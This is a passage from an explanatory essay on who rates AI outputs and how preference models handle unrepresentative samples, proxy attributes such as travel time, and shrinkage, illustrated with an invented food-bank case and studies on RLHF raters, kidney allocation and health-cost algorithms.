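Developers of language models seldom recruit raters with that much care. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that raters are often crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published methods, reports that the raters for an assistant Anthropic trained in 2022 all lived in the United States. Of these raters, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic describes the raters' tasks and says that outside platforms manage the workers, but gives little information about who they are.

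In 2022, Anthropic selected the most prolific workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. This is a sensible way to get work done, but it favours people with many hours to spare. When developers fit one model to all the comparisons, a rater who contributes 1,000 has ten times the influence of one who contributes 100, unless the developers correct for the difference.

The broadest public collection is PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models in which the users rated the answers. Its survey covered 1,500 people in 75 countries and included samples matched to the British and American censuses. Everyone in it was an English-speaking crowdworker, so it leaves out most of the world's population despite covering so many countries.

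Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think unrepresentative samples are relatively straightforward to fix, compared with working out what people mean by their answers. For instance, 49% of PRISM respondents asked for truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale may be right about which problem is harder, but they seem optimistic about fixing samples. The Census Bureau had a national address list and expert staff, and its estimate was still off by 14 points.

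### Weighting the food bank's replies

The easiest correction is post-stratification, which weights each group's replies so that the group counts in proportion to its real size. Each weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Majority replies get 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84, and minority replies get 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. On average, the weighted result is 48%, which is correct. In a preference model, the software would apply the same weights to each person's comparisons when fitting the scores.

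Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few people now have a large influence on the result. A standard rule calculates the effective sample size as the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / (950 × 0.84² + 50 × 4²), or about 679 with unrounded weights. Combining the sampling errors calculated separately for each group gives a 95% margin of about 3.4 points either way, and the 50 minority replies account for over 40% of the variance. The managers therefore know only that support for shortest trips is probably between 45% and 51%, which doesn't settle which rule they should choose.

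Weighting can fail in a worse way, because it is accurate only if the minority residents who replied think like those who didn't. Suppose instead that minority residents with email mostly live near the centre, where drives are short, and 40% of those who reply favour shortest trips. Support for shortest trips is then 54% before weighting and 52% after. Weighting moves the estimate in the right direction, but shortest trips still wins, and the managers could not detect the problem from the replies.

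Only 14% of Household Pulse respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults. The Census Bureau weighted for education and race, but the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that respondents also differed from nonrespondents in their politics and in how rural their homes were, neither of which the survey weighted for. They also reweighted one round of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender, the Facebook survey's main weighting variables. The estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period, so most of Axios–Ipsos's advantage came from recruitment.

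The food bank could instead change whom it recruits. The table compares four remedies using the invented figures. The margins of error are for 95% confidence and assume that 55% of the majority and 20% of the minority favour shortest trips. The last column shows the citywide result if 40% of minority volunteers favour shortest trips.

| Remedy | Majority / minority replies | Citywide margin | Margin for the minority alone | Result if minority volunteers are atypical |
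|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification: weight the replies in hand | 950 / 50 | ±3.4 | ±11 | 52% |
| Quotas: recruit each group up to its share of the city | 800 / 200 | ±3.0 | ±5.5 | 52% |
| Oversampling: recruit equal numbers, then weight | 500 / 500 | ±3.6 | ±3.5 | 52% |
| Lot: draw 1,000 residents and get all of them to answer | about 800 / 200 | ±3.1 | about ±5.5 | 48% |

Quotas give a slightly better citywide figure than weighting, because nobody's reply has to count four times. Oversampling makes the citywide figure a little worse but measures the minority's own view three times as precisely as the original survey. The extra precision is useful if the managers want to fit a separate model for each group or to know how strongly the groups disagree. Neither method helps if the minority residents who volunteer are unusual for their group, because the recruiters would find more of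 the same kind of person.

Only the lottery avoids the problem, and only because everyone it picks answers. In a real lottery some people don't answer, so the managers would probably have to weight the answers as well. They would do better to spend their money on translated forms and repeat visits to 1,000 chosen households than on emailing another 50,000. Some researchers use a language model to predict how the missing people would answer, but the results then depend on how accurate those predictions are.

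### Choosing raters by lot

Organisers of citizens' assemblies combine a lottery with quotas, a method called sortition. They invite people, collect volunteers, and draw a panel at random from the panels that match the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied the method to 1,394 PRISM raters. Each panel had 145 members, the most the pool allowed, and had to roughly match US figures for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

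Many lotteries over such panels are possible. The program picks the one that makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then does the same for the next smallest, and so on. People from groups that are scarce in the pool have a high chance of selection because every valid panel needs some of them.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "Hard Panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the "Soft Panel", they kept all the raters and weighted each by their chance of selection, which resembles post-stratification. Both methods gave each rater's comparisons the same total weight before any demographic weighting, so raters who made more comparisons had no more influence. As baselines, the researchers trained on all the raters without weights, and on 230 raters whom PRISM marks as representative of the United States.

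They fine-tuned Meta's Llama models with direct preference optimisation, then tested them against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. A language model, GPT-5.2, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the trained models' answers. With the largest model tested, training on the Hard Panel beat training on all raters in 61.8% of comparisons and beat training on the 230 American raters in 57.6%. Training on the Soft Panel beat training on all raters in 52.0%.

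Sana and colleagues take this as evidence that representative raters produce models closer to the public's values. But they also prove that the Soft Panel's training objective is the average of the Hard Panel's over all the panels the lottery could draw. A typical Hard Panel is therefore no more representative than the Soft Panel, so something other than representativeness must explain most of the large gap between them.

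Repetition is one possible explanation for the gain. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller datasets were repeated more often. On average, each of the Hard Panel's comparisons was used about 20 times, each of the 230 Americans' about 12 times, and each of the full set of raters' only twice. The models rank in the same order. Sana and colleagues retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps and the ranking held, but each Hard Panel comparison was still used about 12 times. Training on 145 raters drawn without quotas would show how much of the gain comes from repetition. The Soft Panel's 52% is a fairer measure of what representation adds, since its model used the same comparisons as the unweighted one, though part of that gain may come from giving prolific raters less weight.

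The panel met its quotas for groups such as women, Catholics and retired people, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. Still, the study shows that a developer can discard nine-tenths of the comparisons to get a balanced panel without making the model worse on this test.

### Does the mix of raters change the model?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by training separate models on different groups' feedback. Its 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives also rated them higher on this than liberals did.

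The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from each group. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that scored 3.4 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher on it than those trained on Black participants'.

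It is safer to conclude that the groups' different standards carry over into the trained models than that some groups give better feedback. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scores may reflect a standard of emotional awareness closer to that of White liberals. Its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but experts have a standpoint too.

The treatment of disagreement mattered more than the choice of group. Participants disagreed on 85% of the answers. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for training on the majority's rating and 4 for training on only the answers all raters agreed on. Averaging the ratings cut toxicity by 23 points, even though it leaves one example per answer, as majority voting does, so the extra examples from keeping every rating probably explain little of the gain. Majority voting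 seems to discard useful information about how strongly the minority objected.

A skewed sample doesn't always matter. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people picked the better course of action in each of a set of everyday scenarios, giving about 23,000 judgements in all. Their choices were similar across nationalities, ages and genders. Those categories leave out race and politics, which made a difference in the study by Ali and colleagues. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot about toxicity in that study. Agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With that much disagreement, a few members can't represent their whole group, however heavily a developer weights their answers.

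### Who a consistency filter removes

Developers can change even a well-drawn panel by removing raters who seem unreliable, but unreliable ratings are a real problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, one rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that many such answers don't express a preference at all, because people reply to be cooperative or make up a view on the spot.

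They then simulated panels of five PluriHarms raters and took the majority's verdict on whether each request was harmful. Removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, keeping only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, compared with 11 when only the less consistent half was kept.

Race, sex, age, education, income and politics barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, although an analysis of 97 raters could have missed a small effect. The more inconsistent half rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, so filtering out inconsistent raters tends to remove permissive people. The remaining panel could match the census on every demographic quota and still judge requests more strictly than the public would.

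Ghafouri and colleagues treat the permissive ratings as less reliable, but their measure of inconsistency does not fully establish that they are. It compares the spread of a person's ratings on one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread of a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone who gives every question about self-harm a 95 will usually look more consistent than someone who thinks some of those questions are dangerous and others are sensible requests for safety advice, even if the second person would give the same answers next week. The filter may therefore remove some ratings that reflect careful distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering this way produces better reward models.

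Asking raters the same question twice is a fairer test of their reliability. In one proposed low-cost version, developers would repeat 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which would add about 5 to 10% to the cost. Before removing raters who fail, developers could compare their average ratings with everyone else's to check whether the filter would change the panel's views as well as its reliability.

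Repeating questions won't reveal an error that all the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could push a whole workforce's judgements in the same direction. Raters would then agree with one another and give consistent answers when asked again, and each additional rater from the same workplace would add less information than an independent rater would. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no data. If it is right, choosing raters at random would not remove the bias as long as they all worked under the same conditions.

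## Choosing attributes: how efficiency can stand in for group membership

Even if the food bank's managers draw a perfect sample of residents and everyone answers honestly, they still have to decide which facts about a delivery site go into the score. Race and ethnicity are protected traits, meaning that treating people unequally because of them is widely considered wrong or is unlawful, so the managers leave out whether a district is majority or minority. They keep travel time, which seems to reflect only fuel and drivers' hours. But in this city travel time is a proxy, a permitted attribute that carries information about a protected trait because the two are correlated. Anyone who knows that a site is 25 minutes away can guess which group it serves.

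Minority districts could lose out under such a score because long trips really do cost more, because residents' dislike of those districts has affected the weight on travel time, or because the managers are predicting the wrong quantity. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the score alone does not show which one is present.

### Equal need, unequal distance

Suppose a site's score is its need, on a scale from 0 to 10, minus 0.1 for each minute of travel, and that majority sites are 10 minutes away and minority sites are 25 minutes away (the figures are again invented). With a need of 6, a majority site scores 5.0 and a minority site scores 3.5. The minority site's need would have to be 7.5 for the two to tie. If the food bank serves every site that scores at least 5, and need is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both kinds of district, it will serve 40% of majority sites and 25% of minority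 sites.

Many kidney allocation schemes favour patients whose tissue type closely matches the donor's. In *Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Kidney Allocation*, Elalouf and Pliskin (2022) point out that non-white patients are over-represented among people with kidney failure and under-represented among donors, so a rule that rewards close matches makes them wait longer. Black Americans wait about twice as long as white Americans, though matching explains only part of the difference, since doctors also refer Black patients later. Distance also affects allocation, and a patient's address can outweigh medical need. Elalouf and Pliskin quote critics who think geography should count no more than wealth or race.

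### The case for counting minutes

The case for efficiency is stronger than it may sound, because shorter trips let the food bank deliver more food. Suppose its drivers have 600 minutes on the road each day. A round trip takes 20 minutes to a majority site and 50 to a minority site, so they can make 30 majority deliveries or 12 minority ones. If the managers split deliveries 80 to 20, in line with the population, the drivers make about 23 a day, seven fewer than if they made only the shortest trips. The people near the warehouse who would have eaten that food need it as much as those who live farther away.

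The managers' score also penalizes distance quite lightly. A manager who wanted to meet as much need as possible per minute of driving would require a minority site to have two and a half times the need of a majority site. If the majority site's need were 6, the minority site's would have to be 15, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. Under the managers' score, it only has to be 7.5.

This defence depends on drivers' time being scarce. If donors supply only 12 loads a day, the drivers could take all of them to minority districts, and saving minutes on short trips would not feed any more people. The right weight on travel time therefore depends on what the food bank is short of, which residents may not know. The defence also assumes the warehouse's location is fixed. A second depot might cut the 25 minutes to 10, and then equal need would mean equal scores under the same formula. Sometimes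 there is no trade-off to defend, as in the Pittsburgh replay, where poorer areas got more food and the median trip got shorter.

### Prejudice in the weight on travel time

So far the weight of 0.1 has reflected what residents think a minute of driving is worth. Now suppose they subtract only 0.05 per minute, and subtract another 0.75 from any site in a minority district because they dislike the people there. Suppose also that every majority site is exactly 10 minutes away and every minority site exactly 25.

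Residents subtract 0.5 points from a majority site and 1.25 + 0.75 = 2.0 points from a minority site, a difference of 1.5 points. Software that has no district variable can attribute this difference only to the extra 15 minutes, so it learns a weight of 1.5 / 15 = 0.10 per minute. This gives the same score as in the earlier example. Prejudice now accounts for half of the minority sites' handicap, but the formula is the same as in a city whose residents have no prejudice and care more about driving. The fitted model also predicts residents' choices as well as any model could, so its accuracy does not reveal the prejudice.

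Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. How much of the prejudice moves into the travel weight depends on how closely travel time tracks the district. For a straight-line fit, the formula is:

learned weight = true weight + (penalty / gap in average travel time) × B

B is the share of the variation in travel time that comes from the difference between the two groups' averages. It enters the formula through the best straight-line prediction of a site's district from its travel time. The slope of that line is the covariance of district and travel time divided by the variance of travel time, which equals B divided by the 15-minute gap. Multiplying the slope by the penalty of 0.75 gives 0.05 × B, the amount that moves onto travel time, so the learned weight is 0.05 + 0.05 × B. A Bradley-Terry fit behaves in much the same way, but the formula is then only approximate.

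Variation within districts weakens the effect. If some minority sites are close and some majority sites are far away, the data contain evidence that residents mind distance less than it seemed. When half the variation lies within districts, B is 0.5 and the learned weight falls to 0.075. When nine-tenths does, the weight falls to 0.055. Any prejudice that the travel weight cannot capture appears as prediction error. Some of the harm also falls on distant majority sites. With a weight of 0.075, a majority site 25 minutes away loses 1.875 points, although residents would deduct only 1.25.

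Adding more attributes can bring the effect back. Travel time, housing type and the main language at a site may together identify the district almost perfectly, even if none of them does so alone. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address often predicts a person's race fairly accurately. Prejudice can also distort the weight on need. If minority districts are hungrier and residents mark them down, a model without the district variable will underestimate how much residents care about hunger.

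If the trait is missing from the survey questions as well as from the fit, a resident who reads "25 minutes away" may picture a minority district and answer accordingly. Nobody records this guess, so no later analysis can separate the resident's prejudice from a dislike of long drives.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

In the best-known case of a proxy in health care, the problem was the quantity the model predicted. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems use to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. The developers had excluded race from the inputs, which were insurance records of diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs. The program used these records to predict the cost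 of each patient's care in the following year, and health systems treated that figure as a measure of need.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The program automatically identified patients for extra help if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

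The program predicted costs accurately for both groups, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so insurance alone cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, work and childcare as barriers, along with mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Because of the spending gap, predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

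Cost was still a defensible choice of target. The extra help is partly meant to save money, insurers already hold good cost data, and sick people do cost more on average. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten leading programs by how accurately they predicted cost. To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new models with the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. Black patients made up about 12% of the whole sample.

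| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubles between the first row and the last, but the selected group accounts for somewhat less of the total spending. The figure most often quoted from the study is a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in the Black share of patients identified automatically. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation measures the size of the disparity, but the 26.7% is a better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing the target,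 because a real model has to predict illness in advance.

Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758, a drop of 84%. When the study appeared, they were developing a better measure of health and hoped to include it in a future version of the algorithm.

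Organ transplantation has a similar problem. Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* that early research on fairness in kidney placement used surgeons' decisions as a substitute for transplant results, because the results take years to record. A model that predicts those decisions perfectly will also reproduce any bias the surgeons have. Telukunta and colleagues asked 85 members of the public about one such model, and they judged it fair. Their answers are useful evidence about public opinion, but outsiders can't easily see bias in the surgeons' decisions.

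The food bank could make the same mistake with "need". If its staff measure need by how much food a site collected last year, sites that received few loads will appear to need less. A minority site whose true need is 8 might be recorded as a 6, and correcting the weight on travel time would not fix that error.

### Asking which attributes are acceptable

Designers can ask the public which attributes to use instead of deciding themselves. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. They did this before collecting the comparisons of patients described earlier. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. For behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, the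 counts were 53 and 5, and for general health they were 44 and 9. Having dependants came fourth, at 18 and 5. Most people did not find race acceptable as an attribute to consider.

The count for age is inflated because the instructions gave age as an example. The sample also matters, because the oldest respondent was 64 and the later comparisons were between patients aged 30 and 70. The attributes that respondents favour can also conflict with established policy. Elalouf and Pliskin report that the United States and Australia exclude family ties and economic productivity from the ethics of organ allocation, but more respondents wanted to count dependants and contributions to society than to ignore them.

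The team turned the top three categories into age, drinking before diagnosis and a history of skin cancer, and people compared the eight types of patient these produced. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness won 94% of comparisons. An otherwise identical 70-year-old won 56%, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 6%. The fitted weights only broke ties, but in a simulation the program using them matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. The standard program matched every type about 62% of the time.

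When the team replaced the weights with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the matches barely changed. A slight preference can therefore have about the same effect as a strong one when the weights only break ties, and a small amount of displaced prejudice can too if it reverses the order. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, objects that a fixed order also hides how much respondents disagreed, and suggests drawing the weights at random from the range of views in the survey.

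Asking people which attributes are acceptable screens out those that look discriminatory, but it is a poor way to find proxies for group membership, because respondents judge an attribute by what it plainly describes. Few people who accept drinking as a criterion will have worked out which groups drink more. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out race still allows "more subtle and hidden forms of bias".

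The form of an attribute matters as well. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation, and half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. A food-bank resident might likewise consider any trip under half an hour fine and anything longer wasteful. A linear score fitted to that resident's answers would still score a 25-minute trip worse than a 10-minute one, although the resident sees no difference between them.

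### Age and expected life-years

Age is an unusual proxy because it is the protected trait itself. People who want to count it often care about how many extra years a transplant would give. Younger patients usually gain more years from a transplant, compared with staying on dialysis, so age is a convenient estimate of medical benefit.

Age is a rough estimate of how much a patient would benefit from treatment. Suppose a fit 70-year-old would gain eight years from a kidney and a frail 50-year-old would gain five. A rule that favours the younger patient in order to maximise years gained then loses three years. Elalouf and Pliskin call it arguably unfair to exclude people by age alone, and they expect age to become a worse guide to benefit as populations grow older and 60 no longer seems elderly.

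Estimating each patient's life-years directly would fix that example, but older patients would still lose on average. It could also introduce differences between other groups. According to Elalouf and Pliskin, transplanted kidneys survive at rates 10 to 20% lower in Black recipients than in any other ethnic group, so a rule that maximised the working life of each kidney might rank Black patients lower even if it did not know their race. Some health economists also weight each year by its quality, which gives quality-adjusted life-years. If they value life with a certain disability at 0.8 of full health, ten extra years for a disabled patient count as eight. A more precise measure of benefit can therefore disadvantage a protected group more than a cruder measure would.

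Better forecasts can't settle the remaining moral disagreement, because both sides could accept the same estimate of eight years and five and still disagree about who should get the kidney. Supporters of counting life-years say that the purpose of a transplant is to extend life, and that an old patient has already had the years a young one stands to lose. Opponents reply that the rest of a person's life matters as much to them at 70 as at 30, however long it is.

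### When equal treatment is an option

Most of these studies made people choose between two patients or two groups, so participants had no direct way to say that an attribute should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this affects answers to the Moral Machine's questions about self-driving cars. They divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two conditions. In one, people had to choose between killing men and killing women, and 87.7% saved the women. In the other, people could also choose to treat the two equally, and 97.9% chose to do so.

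The same happened for age, fitness and social status, but most people still wanted to save more lives rather than fewer. In another study, 89.9% of people preferred to allow a car on the road that considered only the situation, such as how many people were in danger, rather than one that also considered personal features. Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might show a racial bias, but nobody could conclude from them that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

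In *Reply to*, the Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue that the wording favoured the equal option, because the other two options contained the word "kill" and this one did not. They suggest that fewer people would have picked "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which describes the same policy. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a follow-up, whose third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status.

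Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment in the middle. The most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment, but most users favoured the young. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier forced choices, which may have pulled answers towards those choices. The pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider for a given attribute, so the starting point probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

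The two teams therefore agree about gender and status more than their exchange suggests, and their main dispute is over age. The status result is the clearest warning for anyone fitting a preference model. Users' choices between accidents favoured high-status people, but when the same users could state their preference directly, most chose equality. A model fitted to the choices would have applied a preference that most of them rejected.

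An extra option can change who wins. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) gives a hypothetical vote in which X beats Y by 10 to 6 when everyone must choose, but loses by 4 to 5 when seven people can say they are undecided. In a pilot study about who should get a kidney, the researchers let 62 people ask for a coin flip and made another 60 choose a patient. They concluded that indecision is different from choosing at random, so software shouldn't treat a forced choice as a harmless substitute for indecision. The option may also go unused if a language model replaces people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that models of the GPT-4o generation rarely chose a coin flip when offered one, though training on a small number of human decisions made them do so more often.

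Equal treatment is harder to define for the food bank than for a car. A car that ignores gender gives men and women the same protection in otherwise identical accidents. But if the food bank ignores districts and still considers travel time, it sends less food to minority sites with the same need because they are further away. Its staff would have to ask residents a more specific question, such as whether two equally hungry neighbourhoods should have the same chance of a delivery when one is further away.

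### Comparing the remedies

Managers who find that travel time is a proxy can drop it, change what the model predicts, or include the district when fitting the model and then hold it constant when making decisions. With the district included, the software can estimate that residents subtract 0.05 per minute of travel and 0.75 for a minority district. The managers then leave out the 0.75 penalty by scoring every site as though it were in a majority district. The table applies the fitting choices to two sites with a need of 6, assuming residents have the prejudice described above.

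| How the managers build the score | Weight per minute | Majority site | Minority site | Need at which the minority site ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit district; travel time varies only between districts | 0.10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Omit district; half the variation is within districts | 0.075 | 5.25 | 4.125 | 7.125 |
| Include district, then hold it constant | 0.05 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 6.75 |
| Drop travel time | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

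Holding the district constant is the best remedy for displaced prejudice because it removes the prejudice and still counts the real burden of driving. It requires staff to record the protected trait, which may feel wrong and which some laws may restrict, even though the trait no longer affects any decision. It also fails completely in the simplest version of the example, where every minority site is 25 minutes away and every majority site is 10. The software cannot separate a dislike of minority districts from a dislike of long drives there, because the two always occur together.

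Survey designers can invent their cases, so they can avoid this problem more easily than people who work with historical records. The food bank's staff could show residents minority sites 10 minutes away and majority sites 25 minutes away as often as the reverse. This would remove the correlation from the data, so the software could estimate the two weights separately. Residents would need to see which kind of district each site is in, or they would go back to guessing it from the distance.

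Correcting for the prejudice may remove too much. If minority sites have fewer refrigerators and the score has no attribute for storage, the 0.75 may partly reflect a sensible worry about spoiled food. Adding storage to the score would separate that worry from the prejudice.

Dropping travel time gives equal scores for equal need, but drivers lose the savings that let them feed more people. It may not remove the prejudice, because other correlated attributes can still reflect it. The effect on each group can also be hard to predict. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) had three language models choose among real transplant candidates who were all compatible with the donor. When blood type, height and weight were withheld, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose disproportionately many candidates from ethnic minorities, while Gemini 2.0 Pro did so when it had that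 information. The test covered only 20 kidneys, but it shows that removing inputs can shift models in different directions.

The choice between dropping travel time and keeping it at its honest weight depends partly on why minority districts are far away. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a standard called counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything that follows from membership had changed too. If housing discrimination pushed minority residents away from the centre, they would have lived closer to the warehouse had they belonged to another group. Holding the district constant fails this standard, because it corrects for residents' dislike of the district but leaves the extra 15 minutes in the score. Dropping travel time passes, provided nothing else in the score depends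 on group membership. A manager who thinks today's hungry people should not go without food to make up for past housing policy will reject the standard, and could press for a second depot instead.

Neither remedy fixes a badly chosen target. The hospital program had no race variable to drop, and its inputs included past costs, which the same barriers to care had lowered. Including race and holding it constant might have recovered part of the shortfall, but changing the target addressed the cause and did not require race as an input. The new target still needs checking against measures closer to the real goal, as the researchers did with diagnoses and blood tests. A food bank could do the same by visiting a few dozen households in each district to ask who is skipping meals and comparing the answers with its recorded figures for need.

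## Predicting the preferences of people who were not asked

The food bank has usable replies from 1,000 of the city's 100,000 residents, so its managers have to predict what the other 99,000 want. Preference models do this using replies from similar people. If no minority resident over 70 replied, the software combines information from majority residents over 70 and younger minority residents. The resulting prediction may be good, but the fewer replies a group contributes, the more its predicted view depends on everyone else's replies.

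### Shrinkage towards the average

The simplest form of borrowing is called shrinkage, or partial pooling. It predicts a group's view by mixing the group's own replies with everyone's:

prediction = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of replies from the group. The pooling constant k is the number of replies a group needs for its own data to get half the weight in its estimate.

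Suppose the food bank's software uses a k of 200. The 50 minority replies get a weight of 50 / (50 + 200) = 0.2. Of these replies, 20% favour shortest trips, compared with 53% of the whole sample, so the prediction for the minority is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 53%, or about 47%. The 950 majority replies get a weight of 0.83, and the majority's figure barely moves from 55%, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 35 points to 8.

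This also undoes the effect of weighting the sample, which had lowered citywide support for shortest trips to 48%. If the staff weight the pooled predictions instead of the raw averages, support returns to 53%, giving the wrong rule a majority again.

The best value for k is σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of opinion within the group and τ² measures how far groups' true views typically lie from the overall average. As estimates of a group's true view, the group's own average has an error variance of σ²/n and the overall average has one of τ². Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives w = n / (n + σ²/τ²). For a yes-or-no question σ² is at most 0.25, so a k of 200 assumes that groups typically lie at most about 3.5 points from the average, but the food bank's minority lies 33 points from it.

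| k | Typical distance from the average that k assumes | Weight on minority replies | Predicted minority support | Citywide support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1 | 20% | 48% |
| 8 | 18 points | 0.86 | 25% | 49% |
| 50 | 7 points | 0.5 | 37% | 51% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 0.2 | 47% | 53% |

Software can estimate k from the data when there are dozens of groups. With only two, there is little evidence of how far groups typically differ, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

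Pooling makes the estimate steadier. With a k of 200, the margin of error for the minority falls from 11 points to about 4, but in this case pooling also introduces a bias of 27 points. If the minority's true support were within about 8 points of the sample average, the pooled figure would be more accurate on average. Pooling is also hard to avoid for very small groups, because a district with four replies can only have a raw result of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

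*Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) describes shrinkage as accepting a small bias in exchange for greater overall accuracy. This can be unfair to the most unusual group, whose estimate can get much worse even as total error falls. *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics* (2018) applies the method to towns' crime rates, assuming that the true rates are probably closer to the average than the observed rates. That assumption is reasonable for a town picked at random but poor for a group whose interests are known to differ from the average.

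Changing what the estimate shrinks towards can reduce the damage. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) describes multilevel regression and post-stratification, which predicts each group's view from several characteristics before weighting the groups. The food bank could use it to pull the minority's estimate towards that of other residents who live far from the warehouse, instead of towards the citywide average. This works only if the staff recorded the characteristic that explains why the group differs.

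### Errors about minority raters

A neural network has no explicit pooling constant, but training can have a similar effect. Training reduces the network's total error, and errors on a preference that few raters hold add little to that total.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on constructed users who each had one of five types of preference. Two types were common, held by 60% and 25% of users, and the other three were held by 5% each. A standard reward model correctly predicted 79% of the common users' choices but only 31% of the rare users'. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was mostly predicting that rare users would choose what common users chose. Two methods designed to personalise predictions did little or no better for the rare users, at 31% and 34%.

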